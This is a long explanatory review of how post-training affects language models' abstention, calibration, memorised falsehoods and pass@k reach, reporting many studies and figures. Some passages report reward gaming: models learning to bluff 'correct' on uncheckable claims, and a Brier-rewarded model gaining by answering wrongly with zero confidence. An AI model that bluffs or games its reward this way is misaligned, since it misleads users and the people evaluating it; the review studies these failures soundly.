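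Larger models in the Llama family abstained no better than smaller ones. The researchers also compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, with the instruction-tuned versions of the same models. The reasoning models' abstention on questions that called for it was 24% lower on average. It also fell on mathematics and science questions, where s1.1's accuracy on answerable questions rose. But both reasoning models had learned by imitating another model's written reasoning, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

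Tülu 3 gives a clearer test because its developers released a copy of the model after each stage of post-training. Supervised fine-tuning and preference training mostly increased abstention compared with the base model, although supervised fine-tuning sharply reduced it on questions with missing background. Reinforcement learning with checkable answers, the stage that most directly rewards correct answers, then encouraged guessing by reducing abstention overall.

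When Kirichenko and colleagues raised the reasoning model s1.1's limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens of reasoning, its accuracy rose, but it abstained about as often as before on one set of unanswerable mathematics problems and less often on another. The written reasoning often included doubts that were missing from the final answer. A prompt describing when to abstain increased abstention in both ordinary and reasoning models, so at least part of the loss of abstention is a change in behaviour rather than in ability.

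Newer models show the same pattern. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, compared reasoning and instruction-tuned versions of models from six families. The instruction-tuned versions were better at abstaining than at answering, and the reasoning versions were the other way round, even though the prompt warned that information might be missing. (Some of the questions came from AbstentionBench, so the two studies aren't fully independent.)

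### Rewards for claims that nobody can check

Sometimes a reward makes guessing the safest response. *Honesty Is a Race* studies this with models that judge whether a Python function is correct. A model can answer "buggy" and give an input on which the function fails, which a program can check. It can also answer "correct", which tests can't prove. The researchers rewarded "correct" on every function, buggy or not, to represent bugs that tests miss.

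Before this training, one of the models gave a valid failing input in 73.5% of its attempts. If a valid failing input and a claim that the function is correct each earn 1 point, trying to show the bug earns 0.735 points on average, while the claim always earns 1. Trying to show the bug is the better choice only if a valid failing input earns more than 1/0.735, or about 1.36 points. None of the runs above this break-even point ended with the model bluffing on nearly everything, although some moved towards bluffing early on. Too large a reward caused the opposite error. At three times the break-even reward, two models called only 45% and 52% of correct programs correct.

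The researchers found similar behaviour on logic problems about whether a conclusion follows from a set of rules. After a model had collapsed into bluffing on one version of the task, a simple classifier could still recover the right verdict from the model's internal activity. The reward had changed what the model reported but not its ability to tell the cases apart, much as an error penalty can keep a model from giving correct answers that it still encodes.

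### False statements inside rewarded reasoning

Rewarding a correct final answer also reinforces the reasoning that led to it, including any false statements. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) gives the example of a model that correctly names Mount Everest after writing that the mountain is in Arizona and then correcting itself. Because the final answer earns the reward, training makes the whole response more likely, including the false statement about Arizona.

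Researchers trained six open models on questions from TriviaQA and from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension collection that the models had first studied. They extracted false statements from responses that ended in the right answer and turned each into a multiple-choice question whose options were the false statement and three plausible alternatives. They measured how often each model chose its own false statement before and after the training step that rewarded it. As a control, they did the same with false statements the models made about questions outside the training set.

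After training, the models chose the rewarded falsehoods 4.83 percentage points more often, compared with 0.17 points for the control. On TriviaQA, they memorised falsehoods they had retracted about as strongly as those they had not. The effect lasted through a second pass over the training questions, and weakly constraining the models to stay close to the original reduced it by only about half a percentage point.

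Hard questions did the most damage, possibly because of how the algorithm scales scores. If only one of eight responses is right, it gets the normalised score of +2.65 seen earlier, but if seven are right, each gets only +0.38. The algorithm therefore reinforces a falsehood in a rare correct response about seven times as strongly as one in a common correct response. A model might also reach a new conclusion in a rare correct response, so the scaling strengthens both useful and false steps.

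The researchers then replaced one of the options with "None of the above", which was the correct choice. The models chose it 7.23 points less often after training had rewarded the falsehood, with drops ranging from 4 to 18 points across models and datasets. The control showed no consistent change. Atmakuru and Goyal note that a model choosing a falsehood from a list might not state it unprompted, but they also found that the probability of generating the rewarded falsehoods rose sharply after training.

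An error penalty on final answers wouldn't prevent this, because the final answers were right. Developers could penalise every false statement in the reasoning, but Atmakuru and Goyal warn that this might suppress the trial and error that makes reasoning work. Their warning extends the worry about extrapolation to intermediate steps, and Wang and colleagues have some evidence for it. When they checked every claim in a model's reasoning, its answers improved on questions about a supplied document but got worse on open-ended factual questions. They suggest that the checker may have marked tentative steps as false claims.

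### Fine-tuning on facts the model doesn't know

Supervised fine-tuning can also increase false answers, but in a different way. Its examples always contain an answer, so some researchers suspected that training on unfamiliar facts teaches a model to answer even when it doesn't know. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested a version of Google's PaLM 2 on questions about people, places and works. They called a fact unknown if the model never gave the right answer in 170 attempts, then fine-tuned the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts.

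The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, and its accuracy on other questions fell as it learned them. A simple formula fitted the results well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × known share learned − 8.3 × unknown share learned

Both shares are fractions of the whole fine-tuning set. If half the examples are unknown, predicted accuracy is 36.4% when the model learns every example and 40.6% when training stops after it has learned only the known half. In practice, stopping early or removing the unknown examples avoided most of the harm.

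However, removing every uncertain fact from the fine-tuning data would go too far, because training on uncertain facts helped the model get more of the others right. A model fine-tuned only on facts it had always answered correctly reached 40.5% accuracy, while one fine-tuned on facts it had sometimes answered correctly reached 43.6%. Most of the difference was on other facts the model had sometimes answered correctly, where accuracy was 60.1% for the first model and 69.9% for the second.

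Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* that the new errors come mainly from forgetting rather than from learning to guess. They trained a model on made-up facts that put invented places in real countries. Some of the places had names built from real ones, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Training on a million facts about the name-like places lowered the model's accuracy on real places by 39 points, while training on the coded places lowered it by at most 4 points.

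The codes did less harm than the names, which suggests that training did not simply teach the model to guess. Kaplan and colleagues attribute the difference to overlap between the model's internal representations. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes its answer for Milan towards Greece, in proportion to how similar its representations of the two places are. With 10,000 new facts, forgetting was 2.1, 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 points at four increasing levels of overlap.

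This forgetting is closer to a lost ability than anything an error penalty caused in the earlier experiments, although Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge that the model may still store the facts but be unable to recall them. It is also avoidable. In a test with real questions, ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy on known facts by about 15 points from its peak. Adding a penalty for departing from the answer probabilities of an earlier copy of the model reduced the drop to about 2 points, and the model still learned nearly as many new facts. Another method updated only the attention layers, the parts of the network that combine information from different positions in the text. The model then learned the question format but almost none of the new facts, and kept 93% accuracy on the old ones.

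### How many of the extra guesses are right?

Tests made only of unanswerable questions can't show whether guessing produces correct inferences, because every definite answer counts as an error. Shi and colleagues' experiment also included solvable problems, which allow a rough comparison. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained without unanswerable problems, it got 5 more grade-school problems right per 100 than when it was trained with them, but it also gave definite answers to 77 more unanswerable problems per 100. If about 6% of a user's problems had no answer, the extra right answers would about equal the extra false ones. This estimate leaves out any additional wrong answers to solvable problems, which the accuracy figures don't show.

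Wang and colleagues, who report right and wrong answers separately, gave a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.1 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer, which sets the answer threshold at 10%. On SimpleQA, Qwen3-4B's right answers fell from 2.7% to 0.7% and its wrong answers from 70.6% to 5.0%. It gave about 68 fewer answers per 100 questions and lost only 2 right ones, so about 3% of the guesses it gave up would have been right. That is below even the laboratory's 5% threshold, so most of these guesses would not be worth making there either. On TriviaQA, which also supplied training questions, right answers rose from 33.7% to 41.2% and wrong ones fell from 65.9% to 18.8%. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also found that moderate rewards for abstaining reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger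 models.

Guesses are more likely to be right when the model can work towards the answer than when it has to recall an isolated fact, as on SimpleQA. About one in nine of the extra answers was right on Wei and colleagues' questions that combine several facts. On Mohamadi and colleagues' logic puzzles, about four in five of the answers recovered by asking again were right. Rewarding accuracy encourages all these guesses alike, but discouraging them all would do much more harm on the puzzles than on the isolated facts.

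Models may already have a signal that could help separate answerable questions from unanswerable ones. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that reasoning models often identified missing information within the first quarter of their written reasoning but answered anyway. The researchers penalised reasoning past that point and trained several small models on a mixture of questions, about 60% of them unanswerable. Abstention performance improved by 14.7% on average, and the models largely kept their ability to answer solvable questions. However, the training and test questions came from the same benchmarks, and noticing that a problem lacks a number is easier than judging whether an untested hypothesis is likely to be true.

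## What does post-training do to calibration?

A model can choose sensibly between guessing and abstaining only if its confidence reflects how likely it is to be right. Base models often meet this condition on multiple-choice questions. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested Anthropic's base models, the largest with 52 billion parameters. When the questions had lettered options, the probabilities that the largest models gave the options closely matched how often each was right. Calibration improved with model size, but replacing one option with "none of the above" made it worse.

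Versions of these models trained on human preferences looked miscalibrated, but simply changing the temperature, a number that controls how extreme the probabilities are, corrected much of the problem. At a temperature of 2, for example, a split of 90% to 10% becomes 75% to 25%. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which later papers usually cite for the same problem in a commercial model, found that GPT-4's base version was better calibrated than its post-trained version.

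### Base and post-trained versions of recent models

Expected calibration error is a common measure of miscalibration. Researchers group answers by confidence, measure the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. A model that gave 90% confidence for every answer but got 60% right would have an error of 30 percentage points.

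*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared base and post-trained versions of six open models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. It measured each model's confidence from the probabilities the model assigned to the four answer letters. The table gives accuracy as a percentage and calibration error in percentage points. Its results for the post-trained versions come from tests in their usual chat format.

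| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, post-trained | Calibration error, base | Calibration error, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8 | 69.1 | 6.6 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0 | 79.3 | 5.7 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7 | 73.0 | 4.3 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4 | 83.2 | 4.0 | 13.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5 | 58.1 | 6.2 | 42.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0 | 74.5 | 10.3 | 24.5 |

Post-training made every model more accurate but less well calibrated, raising calibration error by 15.8 points on average. The chat format accounts for only 2.7 of those points, and the training itself accounts for the rest. Outside researchers can't repeat this comparison on a closed model unless its developer gives them the base version.

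Most users never see these probabilities, and a model's stated confidence can be far less accurate. When the researchers asked for a percentage, the average calibration error was 39 points for the base models and 61 points for the post-trained versions in chat format. They asked about all four options in turn, so errors this large mean that the models gave high confidence to many wrong options.

Post-trained models were also more confident in an answer when it appeared in their own turn of the conversation than when the same answer appeared in the user's. When the models stated their confidence as a percentage, the difference averaged 18 points. Presenting the model's answer as the user's therefore reduced overconfidence without retraining.

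### Why training can make a model overconfident

Suppose on a certain kind of question, answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B 40%. A model trained to predict text does best by giving A a probability of 60% and B 40%. If it samples its answers from those probabilities, it is right 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. If training rewards only right answers, the model does better by always choosing A. As its probability for A approaches 100%, its accuracy rises toward 60%, but its calibration gets worse.

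A comparison of training stages in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) fits this explanation. A base version of Mistral-7B and a version with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to predict text as pretraining does, were better calibrated than a version that also had preference training. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite a further cause, which is that the model used to score responses in some preference training often gives higher scores to confident ones, whether or not they are right.

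*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning can improve calibration that earlier post-training had worsened. The researchers took Qwen3-4B-Instruct, whose post-training had ended with reinforcement learning, and trained it further on seven tasks. The average calibration error was 3.4 points after supervised fine-tuning and 13.5 after more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning reduced the error slightly, but only because accuracy rose closer to the model's high confidence. The fine-tuning data covered the same tasks as the tests, so the improvement from supervised fine-tuning may not extend to unfamiliar questions.

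*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) attributes much of the worsening in calibration to what developers measure. They optimise for accuracy and generally don't test calibration, so they may not notice it getting worse.

### Does the model lose its sense of uncertainty?

A model that is badly calibrated after post-training may still represent its confidence internally. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) studied three model families and found a direction in each base model's internal activity that corresponded to its confidence. Adding this direction to the post-trained version's activity changed the confidence it stated. The signal had therefore survived post-training to some extent, and the model may fail to express it accurately. *BaseCal* (2026) also uses the base model's signals to correct the post-trained model's confidence.

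A developer can also correct a model's confidence after the model states it. *BAS* (2026) did this for five models on SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions from earlier sections. It used a separate set of questions to measure how often answers at each level of confidence were right, then adjusted the stated confidence to match. Calibration error typically fell from between 60 and 90 points to low single digits.

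This kind of correction can relabel 95% confidence as 20%, but it can't rank a right answer above a wrong one that the model was more confident in. It also assumes that new questions resemble the ones used for the correction. If a model is right only 20% of the time when it reports 95% confidence on obscure facts, a correction learned from those questions would also lower a sound inference from 95% to 20%, and a system that answers only above a set confidence might then withhold it.

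### The Brier reward and its trap

Developers can instead reward accurate confidence during training with the Brier reward, 1 − (Y − c)², where c is the reported confidence and Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For an answer with a 30% chance of being right, reporting 0.3 earns 0.79 on average, reporting 0 earns 0.70, and reporting 1 earns 0.30.

More generally, if the chance of being right is p, the average reward is:

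1 − p(1 − p) − (p − c)²

The report affects only the last term, which disappears when c equals p, so an accurate report always earns the most.

However, a model can also earn a perfect 1 by always answering wrongly with zero confidence, which beats the 0.79 for an honest attempt at the 30% question. The model can shift to this gradually, because when it reports its confidence accurately, the expected reward is 1 − p(1 − p), where p is the probability that its answer is correct. This is lowest when p is 50%, so below that point any small loss of accuracy increases the reward. The reward would therefore train a model to replace its less likely answers with worse ones, whereas an error penalty makes it withhold them.

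Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, warn that earlier methods that reward only calibration can have this effect, particularly in larger models. The remedy is to add a reward for right answers. If a right answer earns an extra α points, a model that reports its confidence accurately earns on average:

1 + (α − 1)p + p²

The table shows this reward for different values of α.

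| Chance of being right | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.96 | 1.01 | 1.11 |
| 30% | 0.79 | 0.94 | 1.09 | 1.39 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| 90% | 0.91 | 1.36 | 1.81 | 2.71 |

When α is 0.5, a model with less than a 25% chance of being right can still increase its reward by getting worse. When α is 1, a better answer always earns more reward, and Damani and colleagues prove that the model maximizes its reward by giving the answer most likely to be right and reporting its confidence accurately. But Che and colleagues point out that the incentive to improve vanishes as both accuracy and confidence approach zero, and they recommend setting α above 1.

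The difference matters most for questions that a model rarely answers correctly. Raising the chance of a correct answer from 1% to 2% adds 0.0003 to the reward when α is 1, but 0.0103 when α is 2. Training with the larger value therefore rewards a model much more for making an unlikely but correct answer more likely.

The remedy also depends on the Brier reward being bounded. Damani and colleagues note that a logarithmic score also rewards accurate confidence, but it is unbounded and can still favour wrong answers. With an extra reward of 1 for a right answer, a model scored this way would earn more reward by lowering its chance of answering correctly whenever that chance was already below about 27%. A larger extra reward would lower this threshold, but never to zero.

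### Training with the combined reward

Damani and colleagues call their method, which uses α = 1, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). They trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions adapted from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. To vary how much relevant information the model had, they removed one or both of these paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions. For each question, the model wrote out its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence level.

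They then tested the model on six other sets of questions on trivia, mathematics, science and common sense. In the table, "ranking" is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50% is no better than chance. Calibration error is in percentage points, and the other figures are percentages.

| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other sets | Calibration error, other sets | Ranking, other sets |
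|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7 | 53 | 53.3 | 40 | 54 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0 | 37 | 53.9 | 46 | 50 |
| The same, with a separate confidence classifier | 63.0 | 7 | 53.9 | 24 | 58 |
| RLCR | 62.1 | 3 | 56.2 | 21 | 68 |

After training that rewarded only right answers, the model appeared better calibrated on HotpotQA only because it had become more accurate. Its average squared gap between confidence and outcome was 0.37, the same as its error rate, which implies that it reported close to 100% confidence for nearly every answer. It was similarly confident on the other datasets, where its accuracy had hardly changed, so its calibration there got worse.

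RLCR lowered accuracy by about one point on HotpotQA and not at all on the other sets. The RLCR model also answered every question, so its better calibration didn't come from withholding answers. Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward. Prompting the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty only reduced its calibration error on the other sets from 46 points to 39, while an RLCR model that skipped the analysis had an error of 26 points.

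A calibration error of 21 points on unfamiliar tasks is still large, about the size of the gap that made the underconfident model in the earlier example withhold 80 right answers. Damani and colleagues also found that the model sometimes gave high confidence to two contradictory answers. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues had found a similar weakness on unfamiliar tasks in models trained to predict which trivia questions they could answer. The models' predictions helped identify which mathematics and programming problems they could solve, but were poorly calibrated on those problems.

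When Damani and colleagues trained on mathematics instead, RLCR's calibration error on other subjects was 25 points, compared with 49 points when the model was rewarded only for right answers. A short stage of supervised fine-tuning on examples of uncertainty analysis reduced the error to 18 points. But it also cut accuracy on those subjects from 50.9% to 43.8%, below the base model's 47.8%, possibly because the model had forgotten some of what it knew. Some ways of improving calibration can therefore reduce accuracy.

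### Abstaining only after training

An error penalty can make models stop answering altogether, and Che and colleagues use the combined reward to address this. In their version, the model must answer every training question, so it can't learn to avoid them. The developer applies the confidence threshold only when people use the model, hiding answers that fall below it.

With α set to 2, training Qwen2.5-1.5B on the same mixture of questions that had earlier made it stop answering raised its coverage from 47% to between 78% and 81%, and its accuracy from 43% to 69%. The average squared gap between confidence and outcome fell from 0.27 to 0.22. In a single run with the 7B model, coverage reached 98%, accuracy reached 94%, and the average squared gap was 0.05.

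The gains in accuracy and coverage are clear, but the evidence that the smaller model learned to tell its right answers from its wrong ones is weaker. At 69% accuracy, a model that reported 69% confidence for every answer would have an average squared gap between confidence and correctness of about 0.21. If Che and colleagues measured accuracy and confidence on the same questions, the trained model did no better than that. They estimated confidence by applying a simple classifier to the model's internal activity, and they acknowledge that this method limited the 1.5B results. They did not test whether the model could state its confidence in words.

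Applying the threshold during training can bring back the original problem. In simulations, Che and colleagues made the Brier reward constant whenever confidence was below the answer threshold. The reward then provided no signal for correcting confidence in that range, and the model's learned confidence drifted to the threshold.

### What stated confidence measures

A model's stated confidence may reflect how likely it is to stand by an answer more than how likely the answer is to be correct. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested eight post-trained models in two steps. Each model first answered a question and rated its confidence, without being told about the second step. It then saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or reply "I don't know".

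Kumaran used the same ranking measure as in the RLCR table to test how well each model's stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, and how well it separated answers the model later gave from those it withheld. Across 46 combinations of model, question set and prompt, stated confidence was better at predicting whether the model gave an answer than whether the answer was right, by 16 points on average. The probabilities that the models gave to their answers showed no such difference.

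A gap like this could arise even if stated confidence were only a rough estimate of correctness. If a model withheld every answer below 70% confidence, its confidence would perfectly predict its decisions, however poorly it tracked correctness. To check this, Kumaran took the models whose answer probabilities were most informative and removed the part of stated confidence that those probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted the later decision, with a median ranking score of 64%, but its score for correctness was 49%, about chance.

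Measurements inside Gemma 4 were consistent with this. Before the model had seen the second question, a simple classifier could predict from its internal activity whether it would withhold the answer, with a ranking score of about 94%. The best score for predicting whether the answer was right was about 66%. Even so, all the models withheld wrong answers more often than right ones, so their decisions weren't arbitrary.

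If stated confidence partly measures how readily a model commits to an answer, a confidence threshold could exclude correct inferences that the model doesn't readily commit to. Answer probabilities aren't always a better guide. In models that write out their reasoning, they separated right answers from wrong ones less well than stated confidence did in four of seven comparisons, perhaps because the uncertainty is spread across the reasoning.

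Those other signals can also weaken during training. Zhang and colleagues trained models only to answer correctly and filtered the answers afterwards. They measured several confidence signals before and after that training. In Llama-3.1-8B, the model's own signals often became much worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones, especially on Natural Questions and TriviaQA. Most changes in the two Qwen models were modest. A classifier refitted to the trained model's internal activity remained fairly stable.

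Accuracy training lowered the error rate on answered questions, averaged over all levels of coverage (the share of questions answered), in 28 of 36 combinations of model, question set and confidence signal. Often the confidence signal had become worse at ranking correct answers above wrong ones, but the models' higher accuracy made up for it.

Training with RLCR can also make a model's stated confidence follow correctness more closely. On unfamiliar tasks, it raised the ranking score to 68%, compared with 50% for the model rewarded only for right answers. But Damani and colleagues did not measure willingness to commit, so the improved confidence could still be too low for answers that the model is reluctant to give.

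## Does reinforcement learning widen or narrow what a model can solve and recall?

Good calibration helps a model choose which answers to give, but training also changes which correct answers it can produce. Reinforcement learning might teach a model to solve problems it could never solve before. Or it might make the model more reliable at problems it already solved sometimes, but cause it to lose some rarer solutions. Researchers have looked for both effects using tasks with changed rules, hard mathematics problems and facts that models struggle to recall.

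### New rules for a familiar game

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained the open model Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on a card game. The model received four playing cards and had to write an equation that equals 24, using each card's number once. In training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10. In the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt stated the new values. The model could therefore still play only if it had learned to use the values in the prompt rather than always count these cards as 10.

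The researchers first gave the model some supervised fine-tuning, then continued with either more supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, using the same amount of computation for each. They did the same with a navigation task, where the model learned to move by compass directions and then had to use "left" and "right" instead. The table shows the percentage of hands solved and of navigation steps chosen correctly under the new rules.

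| Test with new rules | Starting model | More supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards described in text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards shown as images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

Further supervised fine-tuning made the model much worse at the new rules, without any penalty for false statements. The training examples always treated a king as 10, and the model learned to copy that too. Supervised fine-tuning also hurt performance when the cards looked different. After training on black suits, the model's success with red suits fell from 23.6% to 13.7% with supervised fine-tuning but rose to 41.2% with reinforcement learning.

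The gain on the card game was small, and the best model still failed on 85% of hands. The gain also depended on a checking program that identified errors in the model's equation and let it try again. In a separate comparison, reinforcement learning improved performance under the new rules by 5.99 points with ten rounds of checking, but by only 0.48 points with one. Reinforcement learning also could not repair every earlier loss. When Chu and colleagues applied it to a model that had undergone too much supervised fine-tuning, the model kept using the old rule.

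### How much of the difference comes from the data?

Comparisons like this often give the two methods unequal data. Reinforcement learning trains on several attempts at each problem, while supervised fine-tuning may use a single solution. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters by training Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and evaluating it on twelve other reasoning tasks, including science questions and planning. Reinforcement learning raised the average score on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. Supervised fine-tuning on one correct solution per problem did worse.

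The researchers then used about 39,000 correct solutions for supervised fine-tuning, as many as reinforcement learning had generated, and the score came close to that of reinforcement learning. Adding about 98,000 attempts that ended in a wrong answer closed the rest of the gap. When 90% of the data came from the model trained with reinforcement learning and 10% from a larger model, Qwen3-14B, supervised fine-tuning did better than reinforcement learning.

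Hou and colleagues suggest that the wrong attempts helped because many of them contain correct intermediate steps. If so, a developer who removed every response with a false conclusion would also remove useful reasoning.

They attribute much of the benefit of more data to rare methods. Another language model labelled the methods used in the solutions and found 138, a few common and most rare. Larger datasets covered more of the rare methods. Models trained on the larger datasets used those methods more often on the other reasoning tasks and solved more questions with them.

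These results don't show that developers can do without reinforcement learning, because most of the best supervised data came from a model already trained with it. Some of the scores may also measure formatting. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, the model trained on one Qwen3-14B solution per problem scored 1.1%, far worse than random guessing, probably because it had stopped giving answers in the format required for grading. The study also didn't include the card game, so it's unclear whether more varied data would have prevented the losses that Chu and colleagues found.

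### Solving a problem at least once

A score based on one attempt per problem can't distinguish problems a model rarely solves from problems it never solves. Researchers therefore use pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If attempts at a problem are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of solving it within k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a model solves problem A in 30% of attempts and problem B in 2%. After reinforcement learning, it solves A in 90% of attempts and never solves B. The table gives the average over the two problems.

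| Attempts allowed | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 8 | 55% | 50% |
| 128 | 96% | 50% |

The trained model scores almost three times as high as the original with one attempt, but only about half as high with 128. It could lose the ability to solve problem B because the algorithm trains only on attempts that the model samples. With eight attempts per group, about 85% of groups for problem B contain no correct solution to reinforce. Meanwhile, training on other problems keeps changing the parameters that the model needs to solve B.

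Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. For mathematics, they compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers. The trained models did better with one attempt, in one case by nearly 30 percentage points. As the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up with the trained models and then overtook them on every benchmark. On Minerva, a set of mathematical problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version. On AIME 2024, a 30-problem competition, the base model also solved nearly every problem that the trained model solved.

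During one model's training, its accuracy on the training problems with a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share it could solve within 256 attempts fell. Making the trained model's output more random recovered only part of the loss. Adding a weak constraint to stay close to the original model left single-attempt accuracy similar, but the share solved within 128 attempts was much lower.

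With so many attempts, a model may reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to grade-school problems that a model had answered correctly in fewer than 5% of attempts. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6, but that is too few problems for a firm conclusion. However, the results on programming were similar, and a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

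Distillation, another form of post-training, did widen the range of problems that a model could solve. It uses supervised fine-tuning to train a model on solutions written by a stronger model. A distilled version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved clearly more problems than the base model at every number of attempts. The narrowing that Yue and colleagues found therefore applies to reinforcement learning as developers commonly practise it, not to all post-training.

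### Did the base model already have the solutions?

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, examined 29 grade-school problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B appeared to have learned to solve through reinforcement learning. The model's most probable response to each problem was wrong before the training and right afterwards. They then gave the original model 64 attempts at each problem. It solved 60% of the problems within 4 attempts, 91% within 16 and all 29 within 64.

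The original model solved these problems in 23.5% of single attempts on average, so they were not at the edge of its ability. The result shows that reinforcement learning can produce an apparently new solution by making an existing one more probable, but it can't show what happens on problems that the original model almost never solves.

Some of the improvement was in formatting rather than mathematics. In another experiment, Du and colleagues graded Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with a strict grader, which required the right answer inside a particular marker, and a lenient one, which required only the right answer. A short run of reinforcement learning raised the strict score from 5.0% to 17.5%, while the lenient score changed much less. The researchers got about the same strict score without that training by strengthening a few features of the original model's internal activity, most of them related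 to layout. Longer training did improve the mathematics, raising the lenient score from 30.0% to 40.8% over 2,000 further steps.

A different study claims that reinforcement learning can extend what a model is able to solve. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, attribute the usual limit to problems on which every attempt fails, since these teach the model nothing. Their method has three steps, which they repeat three times:

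1. The model attempts each training problem up to 256 times, which shows how hard the problem is for that model.
2. A teacher writes solutions to 10 problems that the model rarely solves and 10 that it hasn't solved at all, and the model learns from these by supervised fine-tuning.
3. Reinforcement learning continues on problems of suitable difficulty.

The researchers applied this to five models and tested them on two years of AIME problems and on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. With the new method, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points on average. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points on average, but its effect varied widely between models. It raised the share by about 14 points for Qwen3-8B, nearly as much as the new method did, and lowered it by about 15 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Ordinary reinforcement learning can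 therefore widen or narrow the range of problems a model can solve, at least as measured with 256 attempts.

Each round of the full method also included worked solutions from a teacher, so the gain doesn't come from reinforcement learning alone. Yue and colleagues had already found that learning from a stronger model extends what a model can solve. Cai and colleagues argue that the teacher's solutions served mainly to give reinforcement learning something to build on. That is plausible, since they added only 20 per round, far fewer than distillation normally uses.

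The starting scores are also a reason for caution. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a model trained to write long reasoning, solved no AIME 2024 problems on its first attempt and only 16.7% within 256 attempts. Scores this low suggest that a length limit or the answer format may have lowered its results. If so, some of the later improvement might have come from learning to finish within the limit or in the expected format. The paper also reports that 226 of 538 previously unsolved problems became solvable, but for three of the five models its counts don't match its percentages. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, the percentages imply about 53 unsolved problems at the start, but the reported count is 86.

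### A better first try and a wider reach

Whether a better first try or a wider reach matters more depends on whether the user can check the answers. A person who asks a question once and can't check the reply benefits only from a better first try, because they couldn't pick out one right answer among 256 attempts. A programmer with a good set of tests also benefits from a wider reach, because they can run all 256 attempts and keep the one that passes.

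The laboratory from the earlier example is somewhere in between. It gains 100 units from a correct explanation and spends 5 on each check. If the model proposes the correct explanation once in 256 attempts, and each attempt needs a check, the laboratory would spend an average of 1,280 units to gain 100. If reinforcement learning raised the chance to 10%, the average would fall to 50 units and the search would be worthwhile. The correct explanation was within the model's reach before this training, as measured by pass@256, but finding it would have taken more units than it was worth.

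Whether a base model "already had" a solution is therefore a matter of degree. A problem that a model solves once in 10,000 attempts has only a 2.5% chance of counting as solved within 256. If training made the model solve it reliably, this would look like a new ability when measured by pass@256 but not by pass@100,000. Yue and colleagues accept that even random text would contain the right solution given an astronomical number of attempts, but they defend their measure by arguing that 128 or 1,024 attempts are practical.

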